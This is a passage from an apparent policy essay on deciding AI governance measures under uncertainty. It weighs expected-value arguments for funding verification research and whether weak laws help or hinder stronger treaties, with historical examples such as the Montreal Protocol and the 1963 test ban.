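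People can easily overestimate p by confusing it with the chance that the research succeeds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that researchers produce a working tool, a 20% chance that governments then reach a lasting agreement, and a 50% chance that they couldn't have reached it without the tool. Then p is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. So an engineer who is optimistic about the tool can still reach the same estimate of p as the sceptic.

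A pilot project can make sense even for someone who puts p at 1%, because the full project can be dropped if the pilot goes badly. Suppose a pilot costs 0.1 and has a 10% chance of a promising result, which would raise p to 10%, while a bad result would lower p to zero. After a promising result, the full project would have an expected benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, for a net gain of 4. Since the chance of that result is 10%, the pilot is worth 0.4 on average, four times its cost.

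The most serious objection to the break-even rule is that it ignores opportunity cost. It compares research with leaving the money unspent, but funders have other projects. If the next-best project returns 5 for every 1 spent, verification research has to return more than that, so the break-even chance rises to 10%. The optimist should still fund the research, but the sceptic should choose the other project. So when the budget is fixed, disagreement about feasibility can change the funding decision even if both people think the research is worth more than it costs.

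A failed project might also damage the credibility of the people who backed it and make their later proposals harder to pass. If failure costs an additional k, the condition becomes

pV − (1 − p)k > c.

For the sceptic at 5%, the research stops being worthwhile once k exceeds about 1.6, which is more than the cost of the research. A loss that large seems unlikely if the funder openly calls the project a long shot, because people expect some research to fail. It is more plausible if a government has announced a treaty and told the public that the tools to enforce it are nearly ready.

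Critics can also say that V is inflated. A large enough V would justify almost any project, however unlikely to succeed. If V were 10 instead of 50, the break-even chance would be 10%, and the sceptic should not pay. A funder can guard against an inflated V by applying the same estimate of the danger to every project that claims to reduce it. A high estimate then raises the value of rival projects too, so it can't by itself justify choosing verification over them.

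People who disagree about the danger will also disagree about V. If V is 50 for someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, it might be only 5 for someone who puts the chance at 2%, and the second person's break-even chance of success would be 20%. Nora Belrose expects a worldwide pause to do more harm than good, so an agreement to pause would have a negative value for her. She would not find research toward it worthwhile however likely it was to succeed, although she might value the same tools for a different agreement.

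A funder can support several tools at once. In *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust*, Baker (2022) chooses combinations of projects for energy research, where experts and models also conflict and future policy is uncertain. A verification portfolio could include network taps, on-chip meters and better ways of interviewing staff. If half of the projects depended on chips that nobody has designed yet, the others could still produce something useful.

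### Measures that can pass and measures that would be enough

Some measures could pass soon but might not prevent a catastrophe, and the measures that might prevent one are unlikely to pass. RAND's Romanosky and colleagues advise decision-makers to start with what is available, concentrating on the more promising measures that don't need the federal government. They suggest well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in AI systems.

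Modest measures can reduce some harm immediately and lead to stronger ones later. The Montreal Protocol is good evidence for this. In 1987 it required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990 and brought the date forward in 1992. California's SB 53 became law after the stricter SB 1047 failed, but it is too early to know whether it will lead to stronger rules.

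The objection to modest measures is that they may leave the main risk in place while using up the political will to address it. Scher and colleagues add that waiting could make a later agreement harder to verify, because AI chips may spread and their supply chain may become less concentrated. The history of nuclear testing supports the worry about political will. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which removed the fallout that had alarmed the public. Testing continued underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force. But the 1963 treaty protected people from fallout, and nobody knows whether a full ban would have come sooner without it.

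In experiments reported in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a milder policy, which enrolled households in green energy plans by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the milder policy would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. This suggests that a legislator who backs an incident-reporting law should say plainly which dangers it won't address.

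The case for voting for a weak law that could make a strong treaty less likely depends on the treaty's chance without the law and how much the law would reduce it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% with no new measures, 19% with the weak law and 5% with the treaty. If the treaty has a 10% chance of being adopted without the weak law, the overall risk is 18.5%, and passing the law lowers that risk unless it cuts the treaty's chance to below about 3.6%. If the treaty starts with a 40% chance, the law raises the overall risk if it cuts that chance to below about 35.7%. People should therefore usually accept a weak measure if they think the strong one is nearly hopeless, but worry about even a small loss of support for the strong one if they think it is within reach.

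A weak law is more likely to help if it creates something a stronger measure will need, such as trained auditors or a reporting system, and if it doesn't block other action. A weak federal law that cancelled stricter state laws could leave people less protected than no federal law at all. Legislators can also prepare for a stronger measure while they pass a weaker one. Scher and colleagues want a draft treaty ready for when world leaders decide to act, and writing one costs little compared with enforcing it.

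### What experts cannot settle

Mina Narayanan and her CSET colleagues distinguish factual assumptions from normative ones, which concern values and how the world should be. Experts can estimate how long a pause would delay a new medicine and how much it would reduce the chance of catastrophe, but deciding how many patients should wait for a given reduction in that chance also requires a value judgment. Lempert treats scientific evidence as one input into decisions that also depend on a society's values.

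Even the number V in the calculation about research involves such judgements. It depends on how much weight to give future generations and whether to count lost economic growth in the same way as lost lives. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, noting that society imposes strict safeguards against far smaller risks, such as nuclear accidents. Experts can check that factual comparison, but the public and its representatives should decide whether AI should have to meet the same standard and what people should give up to meet it.

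The same is true of who should bear the costs and who should have the power to stop a company's work. Experts can explain that an international inspectorate would detect more cheating than national regulators, but some citizens may reasonably accept more cheating to keep that power in their own country. A legislator who votes against an audit law because she thinks it would burden companies too much should give that reason rather than tell voters that experts found the law infeasible.
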